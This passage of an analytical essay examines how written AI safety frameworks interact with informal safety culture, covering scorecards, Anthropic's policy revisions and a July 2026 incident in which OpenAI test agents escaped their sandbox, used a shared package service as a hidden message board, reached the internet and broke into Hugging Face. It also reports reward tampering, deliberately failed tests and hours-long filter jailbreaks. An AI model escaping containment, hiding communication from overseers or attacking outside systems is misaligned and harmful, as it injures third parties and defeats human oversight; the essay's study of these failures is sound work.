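xAI came second on culture but last of all twelve companies on risk treatment. Its marks for tone rested partly on a statement that it "seriously considers safety and security". It got 50% for risk culture because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic received the same mark for requiring regular training in information security, which is useful but has little to do with noticing that a model is behaving strangely.

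NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture. Its framework describes safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs of risk. Such interviews could be a good way to collect knowledge that engineers would not think to write down. But the assessment was based on the framework alone, so NVIDIA received credit for describing the interviews whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

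Anthropic's score of 90% for speaking up reflected much more specific promises. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are valuable, but the anonymous channel, like OpenAI's formal one, was for breaches of the policy, so it would do little for the researcher with the odd transcripts.

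A score of zero can be equally misleading, because a company might protect people who report concerns under a general employment policy but get no credit if its AI framework didn't mention this. Employment terms can also discourage criticism. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Anyone studying dissent there would have learned more from the exit agreements than from the company's Preparedness Framework.

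Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be too low for a company with good practice and a vague document, and too high for one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. The scores are a useful record of what companies have promised in writing, but weak evidence of how staff behave.

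Developers' rankings can change considerably depending on the evidence used. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, largely because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard covering a wider range of company conduct, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

The scoring system also gave culture very little weight. Culture made up a tenth of the governance score, and governance was a quarter of the total, so the three culture criteria together accounted for 2.5%. If OpenAI had added promises that raised its speak-up score from 25% to 90%, its total would have risen by only about half a percentage point. A company trying to improve its overall score would have gained more by working on other criteria.

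Companies also lost marks for wording such as "we may consider", because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise. Penalising this wording is reasonable if the framework is meant to hold a company to account. It is harder to reconcile with the research on enabling rules, because staff sometimes need room to depart from a plan. A company could improve its score by replacing judgement with a fixed procedure, even if the judgement had worked well.

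But the scoring system does not explain every gap in the frameworks. The search for previously unknown risks counted for 5% of the total, twice as much as culture. Companies could have gained marks by committing to look for problems outside their lists, but nine of the twelve scored zero on this item and none scored above 10%.

A footnote to the assessment gives one possible example of displacement. In 2022, Anthropic described open-ended "red teaming", in which people attack a model without working through a fixed list of dangers. The May 2025 version of its policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, did not commit the company to this. The practice existed before the framework, so it meets the first condition for a claim of displacement. The researchers could not tell whether the practice had continued without appearing in the policy or had been a discontinued experiment, so it is unclear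 whether the second condition is met.

### MIRI's objection and the case for thresholds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, is an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Two of its researchers, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, criticised the frameworks' reliance on capability tests in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). When a model succeeds at a test, the testers know it has at least that level of ability. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have given poor instructions, or someone may later find a better way to use the model. A sufficiently capable model might also fail deliberately.

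Frameworks often let a developer continue with lighter safeguards if its evaluations find no sign of a dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart considered evaluations useful, particularly against some kinds of misuse, but argued that developers should not rely on them as the main way to keep AI safe. They also doubted that tests could reliably forecast the abilities of future models or assess the risks from models that act on their own.

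Their criticism would hold even if no unwritten practice had declined. A developer with alert staff and an excellent safety culture still could not prove that its model lacked a dangerous ability. The argument makes unplanned observation more valuable, because someone reading transcripts may notice behaviour that no test was designed to reveal. But it gives no reason to think that person would notice everything. MIRI's preferred remedy is to stop building more capable systems.

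Defenders of the frameworks made a more practical argument. In *We're Not Ready*, an essay from October 2023, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky wrote that he would pause AI development if the decision were his alone. He saw responsible scaling policies as a good compromise with the many people who disagreed, because people who expect danger soon and people who think it is decades away can agree on what a company should do if a particular ability appears. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that a promise to stop under stated conditions is easier to obtain than an immediate halt with no agreed conditions for resuming.

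Both men had connections to Anthropic, where Hubinger worked and Karnofsky's wife was president, but their argument can be judged on its merits. An agreed threshold could also make stopping easier for employees, and in this way the frameworks could protect informal warnings. A manager may accuse a researcher of overreacting for halting a run on instinct, but that is harder to do if the company has already promised to stop at that point.

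This protection covers only dangers for which the company has written a threshold, and it depends on the company keeping its promise. Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, although Stelling and colleagues credit it with explaining the change at length. They conclude that the frameworks are better suited to helping companies develop their own methods than to letting outsiders hold those companies to account.

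### Jan Leike's resignation

On 17 May 2024, the day Google DeepMind published its framework, Jan Leike explained on social media why he had resigned from OpenAI. He had jointly led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. He wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

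Leike's statement is one of the best-known claims that an AI developer's safety culture declined. It came only five months after OpenAI adopted a framework, but he blamed commercial priorities, and his wording fits that explanation better than displacement. He said that both culture and processes had lost out. If the framework had drawn effort away from unwritten practice, the formal processes should have gained at the expense of the culture. He also listed "preparedness" among the subjects that he thought needed more attention, which suggests he didn't believe formal safety work was already getting too much.

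The timing supports the same conclusion. Leike described a problem that had developed over years, so at least part of it came before the framework of December 2023. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received that share. Research teams and products needed the same hardware, so commercial pressure could have weakened safety work by diverting computing power to products.

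Leike's statement is limited evidence because he was leaving after a dispute and gave no examples of warnings that people ignored or runs that they should have stopped. He also led a research team, while a separate Preparedness team ran the framework, so he may have known little about how it affected people doing required tests. Publishing a framework could also have made OpenAI's leaders feel safer, as following the rules did for NASA's staff, and led them to give less attention to other safety work. Showing that this happened would require emails or meeting notes in which managers turned down a safety team's request because the framework already covered the problem.

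## Anthropic's account of its own policy, 2023 to 2026

Several people at Anthropic have described how a framework affected their work, in much more detail than Leike did. The fullest account is by Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full time in January 2025, and then led the work on version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day, Karnofsky (2026) explained what he thought the old policy had done well and badly, and stressed that the views were his own.

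Karnofsky had always wanted such policies to act as a forcing function. He had come to think this works when a public goal is ambitious, achievable and clearly worth achieving. If the goal isn't all three, people may put their effort in the wrong place or come under pressure to misjudge the risks.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic had changed the policy several times before the rewrite. The table is based on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

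| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy, with AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent full assessments; a reasoned case that a model is safe instead of preset tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the security standard |
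| 3.0 | February 2026 | Roadmap and Risk Reports added; general pause commitment dropped |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic may pause even where no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff |

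The first version of Anthropic's policy required staff to repeat their full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 Anthropic extended this to six months, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough testing and better methods.

Here a developer itself states that a framework requirement took time from work the framework did not measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. But the statement is a single sentence and gives no figures for how much time the teams lost. The neglected work was also formal testing, which is quite different from reading transcripts without being asked. Anthropic corrected the rule after about a year and presented version 2.0 as the product of practical experience. Rules that staff can repair are part of what Adler and Borys meant by enabling bureaucracy.

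Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is repairing a rule or weakening it. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month it began applying the standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get around the safeguards on a publicly available model. That may be right, but a company that could not meet its standard would also have had a reason to make the same change.

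### Many teams and one public goal

A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer tried to block. The policy's third safety level, ASL-3, required Anthropic to make its models hard to jailbreak for help with certain weapons, especially biological ones. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the level of protection it did without something very like the policy.

Pressure to meet this standard was the main reason researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. But Karnofsky gave much of the credit to coordination. Engineers had to build the filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the filters had blocked, decided which customers deserved exemptions, and checked that partner companies used the same filters.

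These people had different managers, priorities and ideas of what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, met them regularly and could point to a goal the company had announced publicly. Karnofsky thought that without the policy, some teams would have prioritized the work and others would not, so the overall protection would have been weak. This matches what fairness practitioners had told Madaio and colleagues about work outside official processes.

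It is uncertain how much protection the company gained. In the discussion below Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that anyone could jailbreak a model in about ten hours. That would be a minor obstacle for a group spending months on a weapon. Another commenter pointed out that the example Habryka gave involved a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. A member of the team that produced the example replied that the team had later also bypassed the biological filters, in roughly 40 hours, and that the developer had patched the flaw after the team reported it.

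Forty hours would not stop a determined group, although someone who sends many suspicious requests is easier to catch. Karnofsky felt "pretty uncertain" that the protection had been worth so much energy. He was much more confident that a written goal could get a company to do difficult work across departments.

### Bandwidth limits and "unsexy" security

Weights are the files that contain a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. To reach ASL-3 security, Anthropic expanded its security work and concentrated on a few measures, most prominently a limit on outbound bandwidth. Because the weights are very large, restricting how fast data can leave the network gives the company more time to notice a theft.

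Karnofsky thought the bandwidth limit was a reasonable bet. But he worried that the focus on it, and on protecting weights generally, might have led the company to invest too little in what he called the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against a wide range of attacks. He took some of the blame, since he had encouraged the emphasis on weights.

Employees also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled colleague with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others did not expect protection against such people, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the bandwidth limit. If he is right, the bandwidth limit, the company's most prominent security measure, did not determine whether Anthropic met the standard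 under either reading.

A later announcement fits his worry. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. During the delay it assigned more people to security work, and they repaired more than 18,000 weaknesses in the company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The total doesn't show how serious the weaknesses were or how long they had existed, and a company that grows quickly can build up a backlog of them under any policy.

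Even if the worry is correct, it is weak evidence of displacement. Karnofsky said that Anthropic might have done too little general security work, but he did not say that it had once done more. Much of this work, such as installing updates or removing old permissions, is also easy to write down. Some of it depends on tacit knowledge, as when an experienced analyst senses that a seemingly routine alert is a real intrusion, but he did not mention losing any such skill. He described a rule that distorted priorities by favouring some formal tasks over others. Anthropic's remedy was to add written goals for general security to its new Roadmap.

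### Thresholds the company could not afford to reach

Anthropic's next, more demanding thresholds included one for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons capable of causing mass casualties, and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would have these abilities within two years. Employees generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers.

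Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much by other means. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky said that work towards the next level lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3, and that staff could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement did not apply soon.

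The thresholds also made it harder to assess the models honestly. If staff found a model had crossed one, the policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards would be ready in time. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

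He can therefore testify to the pressure, but not to a wrong decision it caused. He may also not have been in a position to notice one. At NASA, the problem with the O-ring decisions was visible only when they were viewed as a series.

The tests were inconclusive enough that pressure could affect how Anthropic judged the risk. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies end.

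When Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, it chose caution and applied the ASL-3 safeguards, which placed a reasonable burden on the company. At the next level, caution would have meant stopping, so the 2025 decision does not show how staff would have judged a similar doubt when much more was at stake.

### The report that exposed weaknesses

Before applying ASL-3, Anthropic wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Karnofsky helped write the resulting safeguards report. Writing it required collecting information from many people who each knew part of the system, and this showed where the defences were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most. Anthropic also said the report had improved its own understanding.

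This is good evidence in favour of codification. Without the report, the knowledge would have remained scattered among teams, and no one could have seen how it was connected. Vaughan found that less information reached the higher levels of NASA's launch reviews, whereas writing this report seems to have brought information together, at least for the people who wrote it.

The report also affected later decisions. When colleagues proposed changing a filter or exempting a customer from it, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This gave employees a polite way to question a decision that might increase risk, as the catheter checklist gave nurses in Michigan a way to correct doctors. Karnofsky liked that this discouraged such changes without forbidding them. He did not say how often anyone abandoned a change because of it.

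### Dangers without a case attached

Karnofsky also listed the risks of a policy that demands a lot of work for little safety benefit. The employees who care most about safety often do the compliance work, so it may divert them from more important tasks. People who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Others may turn against safety work altogether.

The first two dangers are displacement, or something close to it, and Goodharting. But Karnofsky presented them as risks of badly designed policies, and gave no example of a person who had abandoned useful work or a team that had met a requirement without serving its purpose. He did say that the old policy had distorted work on safeguards and risk assessment "on a daily basis". He seems to have been referring to the focus on weights and the pressure over thresholds.

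He gave no example of an informal practice that had declined, such as reading transcripts without being asked or stopping a run on instinct. This is only weak evidence that no such practices declined, because he was explaining a change of policy and had no particular reason to discuss them.

Habryka made the broader claim that AI safety researchers had put most of their resources into tests and conditional commitments, because many hoped that companies or governments would agree to slow down once models crossed certain thresholds. He considered this a huge waste, since no such agreement followed. Other participants in the discussion thought he had overstated how many people moved into this work. His alternative was campaigning for an immediate slowdown, so even if his estimate was right, his claim is more about political strategy than practice inside developers.

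### A promise that employees believed

The argument over version 3.0 produced some evidence about culture that is missing from Karnofsky's cases. Habryka recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". At several events, employees said that Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Habryka, who had some background in computer security, told them that this level of protection was unachievable. He remembered that most dismissed his doubts and some told him to defer to the company's head of security. Others outside Anthropic reasoned that the goal must be feasible because the company had committed to it.

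If his memory is accurate, a written promise made people less willing to listen to an informal warning, much as following the rules had reassured NASA's staff. But this is one critic's recollection of conversations in which he turned out to be largely right. Another commenter, who had discussed similar security goals with funders and policy researchers, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy as a reason for pursuing them.

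The conversations also suggest that the policy had created an unwritten expectation among some employees that their company would stop under certain conditions. This shared belief can make it easier for a researcher to stop a run, and Version 3.0 could weaken it. That loss of culture would not be displacement, because it would come from removing a written rule.

Employees disagreed about how firm the promise had been. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended such policies as "pauses done right", once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear. He said in 2026 that he had only been explaining the policy, not claiming that it would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, admitted that he and some colleagues had presented the commitments as much more binding than they were. He called this poor judgement in a reply quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz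 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

### How version 3.0 responds

Karnofsky thought that Anthropic had been using one list of thresholds and safeguards to advise the whole industry, assess the company's own risks, and make staff build safeguards. Version 3.0 has a separate part for each purpose.

Anthropic's policy now presents the most demanding safeguards as recommendations for all developers. The company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it will not promise to follow the stricter recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without similar protection.

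Some conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. A developer seldom knows enough about its rivals to be sure that either condition applies.

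To motivate staff, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (work on making models pursue the aims their developers intend). It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to meet it. Karnofsky expected people to work towards the goals because missing them would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews.

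Performance reviews could recreate the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described if they reward only work on the Roadmap. When Anthropic's staff wrote the Roadmap, they tried to limit this problem by asking whether they might later wish they had spent the effort elsewhere. That question helps them choose better goals, but it gives no credit to someone who notices a danger the Roadmap leaves out.

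The first results show the Roadmap working roughly as intended. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people to find them. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Finding jailbreaks is also relatively easy to measure, so this early success is weak evidence about work that is harder to measure.

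Under another goal, something like the transcript-reading habit would become a formal system. Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI models search them for worrying behaviour, including by other models. Such a system could find far more than a few alert researchers could, and it would continue after they left. But researchers could also come to think they no longer need to look, which would be a problem if the models missed a kind of behaviour that no one had described to them.

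### Risk Reports and who reads them

Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models, including some it uses only internally. The report must cover the company's overall level of risk, explain why the benefits justify it, and mention important departures from safeguards the company described earlier. Karnofsky thought honest reports would be easier to write now that a finding of high risk would not automatically require a pause.

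The procedure gives staff more room to raise doubts than a list of tests does. Colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the draft, and their comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive them. A researcher who had seen a model search for its own logs could object if the report described the model's behaviour as reassuring, but only if she were consulted. The next report might also be months away.

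Version 3.4 reduces the number of employees who see the full report. At least 200 now receive it unredacted, while other regular-clearance staff get a version with as few redactions as possible. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That reason is sensible, but staff who get the redacted version can't object to any reasoning that was removed from it.

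The same version allows a report to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would help authors be thorough without adding last-minute developments. The change suggests that the company had again noticed a conflict between a deadline and the quality of the work, two years after it relaxed its assessment schedule.

The policy was still in use in late 2026. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said that Anthropic had activated part of it.

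### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky accepted that giving a company more freedom to do the right thing also gives it more freedom to do nothing. A developer could satisfy version 3.0 by publishing a vague Risk Report and an easy Roadmap. He replied that the quality of the documents would be visible, and that good ones would put pressure on competitors to match them. He thought that such policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously.

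This admission is important because he designs frameworks. If he is right, a framework depends on the unwritten commitment of the people who carry it out and cannot replace that commitment. A company without such people could then copy the visible parts of Anthropic's policy and gain little, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) were concerned that the new system relies largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. It must commission an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Karnofsky said the company wanted regular reviews sooner, but had little experience with them and trouble finding reviewers without conflicts of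 interest.

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first. The dropped pause commitment concerned them most, because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying the policy more closely, they viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not follow. They also valued the new information about internal models, but still worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without offering similar reports.

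Mowshowitz was less forgiving. He agreed that Anthropic should announce the change before it had to break the old promise, but argued that people had relied on that promise and that the company should lose trust as a result. He expected the Roadmap to do some good, but thought an aspiration does little to restrain a company that later prefers to do something else.

He also quoted Chris Painter of METR, who warned of a "frog-boiling" effect in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Without a fixed threshold, employees lack an agreed point at which to object, which is a serious problem for unwritten practice. If each Risk Report describes slightly more risk than the last, staff may come to accept a level that would have alarmed them at first, as NASA's engineers did. Anthropic can reply that its reports assess the total level of risk and must discuss changes since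 the previous report. That will help only if readers compare several reports and are willing to say when the risk has become too high.

Anthropic's decision to delay training in late 2026, which no rule required, gives the flexible approach some support. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, although it came a few months after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. One delay of a few weeks shows some willingness, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if it might lose its position by stopping.

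### An interested witness

Karnofsky has reasons to defend the change. He led the work on version 3.0, works for Anthropic and is married to its president. A pause could have been very expensive for the company. Some of his statements, including the remark about neglected security, look like admissions that hurt the company, but they also support his argument that the old policy needed replacing.

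This account has some support from others. Habryka, a harsh critic of Anthropic, said that Karnofsky's comments on the policy had been reasonable and consistent over the years. Drake Thomas agreed that strict thresholds tied to fixed safeguards had led to poor priorities and distorted incentives. But Thomas is also an Anthropic employee and had probably heard the same arguments inside the company.

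The remark about three-month assessments is harder to dismiss as a justification for version 3.0, because it accompanied the changes of October 2024, four months before Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite. Anthropic was still promising then not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company had an interest in making its schedule easier, but it did not yet need to argue that firm commitments were a mistake.

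### Writing a threshold down and attaching a penalty to it

Karnofsky's evidence about thresholds does not show that writing them down caused the pressure. Anthropic had attached a severe consequence to the thresholds, and an unwritten rule to stop when a model becomes too dangerous would have created much the same pressure. NASA's managers had made no public promise to pause flights, but they were still under strong pressure to conclude that the next launch was safe.

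The safeguards report was also a written document from the same company and period, but its main purpose was to explain safeguards that were already nearly ready. Looking for weaknesses didn't risk halting the company's work, and the report identified some. This suggests that the consequences of an unwelcome answer matter more than whether the answer is in writing, although two cases at one company can't establish this.

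A written threshold can still make the pressure worse by concentrating it on a single judgement. If everything depends on whether a model has passed that threshold, everyone with an interest in the result knows whom to persuade. Spreading the decision over a longer report reduces that problem, but also makes it easier for managers to acknowledge a danger and proceed anyway.

An employer could also reduce the personal stakes of a finding by having people with nothing to lose from a pause decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's plans for outside review are a small step in this direction. In October 2026, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methods of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. An employee could have raised the same doubts but would have had more to lose.

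## Warnings missed before the agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through long tasks on its own, using tools such as a command line. OpenAI staff had seen agents breaking similar rules more than six weeks earlier. Two weeks before the breach, on-call staff investigated an alert about agents taking the same test and advised that the run could continue. They were in much the same position as the researcher with the odd transcripts. OpenAI's account of the breach includes several decisions that now look like mistakes, whereas Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic but no resulting bad decision.

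### The test and the models

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model must find and exploit software weaknesses. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI explained that it uses such tests before a release to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs. It ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking requests, because the filters would have hidden the models' full ability.

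The Preparedness Framework has a very similar requirement. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI measures a model's dangers by testing it at its most capable settings, using a variant that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. The company therefore has to run models with some of their protections switched off.

Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's public model of about the same size, played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard tasks and cooperate with other agents, and only a few employees used it. The company was therefore applying a pre-release test to a model that would never come up for a release decision. The framework requires most of its reports and sign-offs at that decision.

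Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access but could download software from an internal package service that the agents shared. The agents turned this service into a message board, and later into a route to the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

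### From the first sighting to the breach

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another notes during training runs, then reached the internet | Around 26 May, a team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service during an ExploitGym test | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
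| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the rebuilt service | Staff reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8–10 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No reported response |
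| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect the agents with Hugging Face and announce what had happened |

OpenAI has not named the team that made the sighting in late May, explained why the team was looking, or said whom it told. The agents were not discreet. In the first note on the message board, dated 12 May, an agent asked other agents to upload a missing file.

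In May or June, OpenAI began training the model that later led the attack, according to its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report. During training, agents sometimes earned a reward after tampering with their surroundings to finish a task, which probably taught the model to tamper more often. If someone had followed up the May sighting, they might have changed what the model learned.

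The alert of 27 June concerned agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other systems. They therefore knew the most important facts two weeks before the breach. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for letting the run continue. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and as far as they knew, the activity was still inside the research network.

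By 5 July responders had found an unauthorised account and software that let agents run commands on the package service, which together showed that agents had gained administrator control. Responders closed the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know the board had existed or understand why it mattered. They saw the incident as a software flaw, and once staff had patched it, they had no obvious reason to keep the tests on hold. Agents had internet access again just after midnight GMT on 8 July.

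Over the following days the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed none of this at the time. The alert of 19 July came six days after the break-in ended and concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected it with Hugging Face only the next day. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible.

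In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July alert, but the public did not learn of the May sighting or the June advice until 26 August. That day, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it admitted a mistake, writing that they "should" have and that weaknesses in escalating warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

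### Which rules applied

The Preparedness Framework clearly covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. That rating requires strict security controls, including on-call staff to monitor and respond to incidents around the clock. It also requires safeguards against misuse before outside release and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

It is less clear whether the framework covered the research model. It extends to agents used only inside the company if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. OpenAI gave no rating for the research model in its announcements that summer.

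People were already arguing about the safeguards for internal use. In February, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

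The framework's wording partly supports each side. It lists the safeguards under the High rating without making them conditional on long-range autonomy, but the accompanying description of the risk refers to a model that also has that capability. The Hugging Face agents had worked by themselves for days, so OpenAI could hardly use the same defence again.

OpenAI had AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged worrying behaviour, a safeguard that would have been especially useful here. It ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

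The framework also gives "trying to escape a container" (a type of sandbox) as an example of evidence that a model does not reliably follow instructions. The team had seen something very close to that in late May. But the example is in an appendix on how to judge safeguards, and the framework does not tell an employee who sees such behaviour to stop the run or call anyone.

### Whether the model had reached Critical

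On 25 July, a month before the technical report, several critics argued that the breach showed OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold, at which its framework calls for a halt to development. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Nolan (2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...*) that the model "looks awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said that if the model did not meet the definition, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

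A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, and the evidence differs for each. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnson accepted that this wording was vague, and that OpenAI might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. The agents did gain that kind of control over a machine at OpenAI on 19 July, but they used a flaw that was already public, so it remains doubtful that they reached Critical in this way.

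The case is much stronger for the second route, which is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI wrote in its technical report that agents had shown they could "successfully attack hardened production environments". OpenAI could have replied that hundreds of agents working together are not what the framework means by a model, or that the agents got in partly with passwords and keys that users had left exposed on the web, but it made neither argument. A spokesperson gave Nolan no answer on the question and promised a technical report, which gave no rating either.

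OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its 7 August announcement about Astra, that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but it did not mention the research model. This made little practical difference by then, because OpenAI had stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July.

The rating would have made more difference earlier, because it would have required stronger safeguards during development. But OpenAI could not have applied it until someone recognised what the agents could do. The staff who saw the agents in May and June were well placed to raise the question, but there is no published account of anyone doing so.

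### What the outside investigators could see

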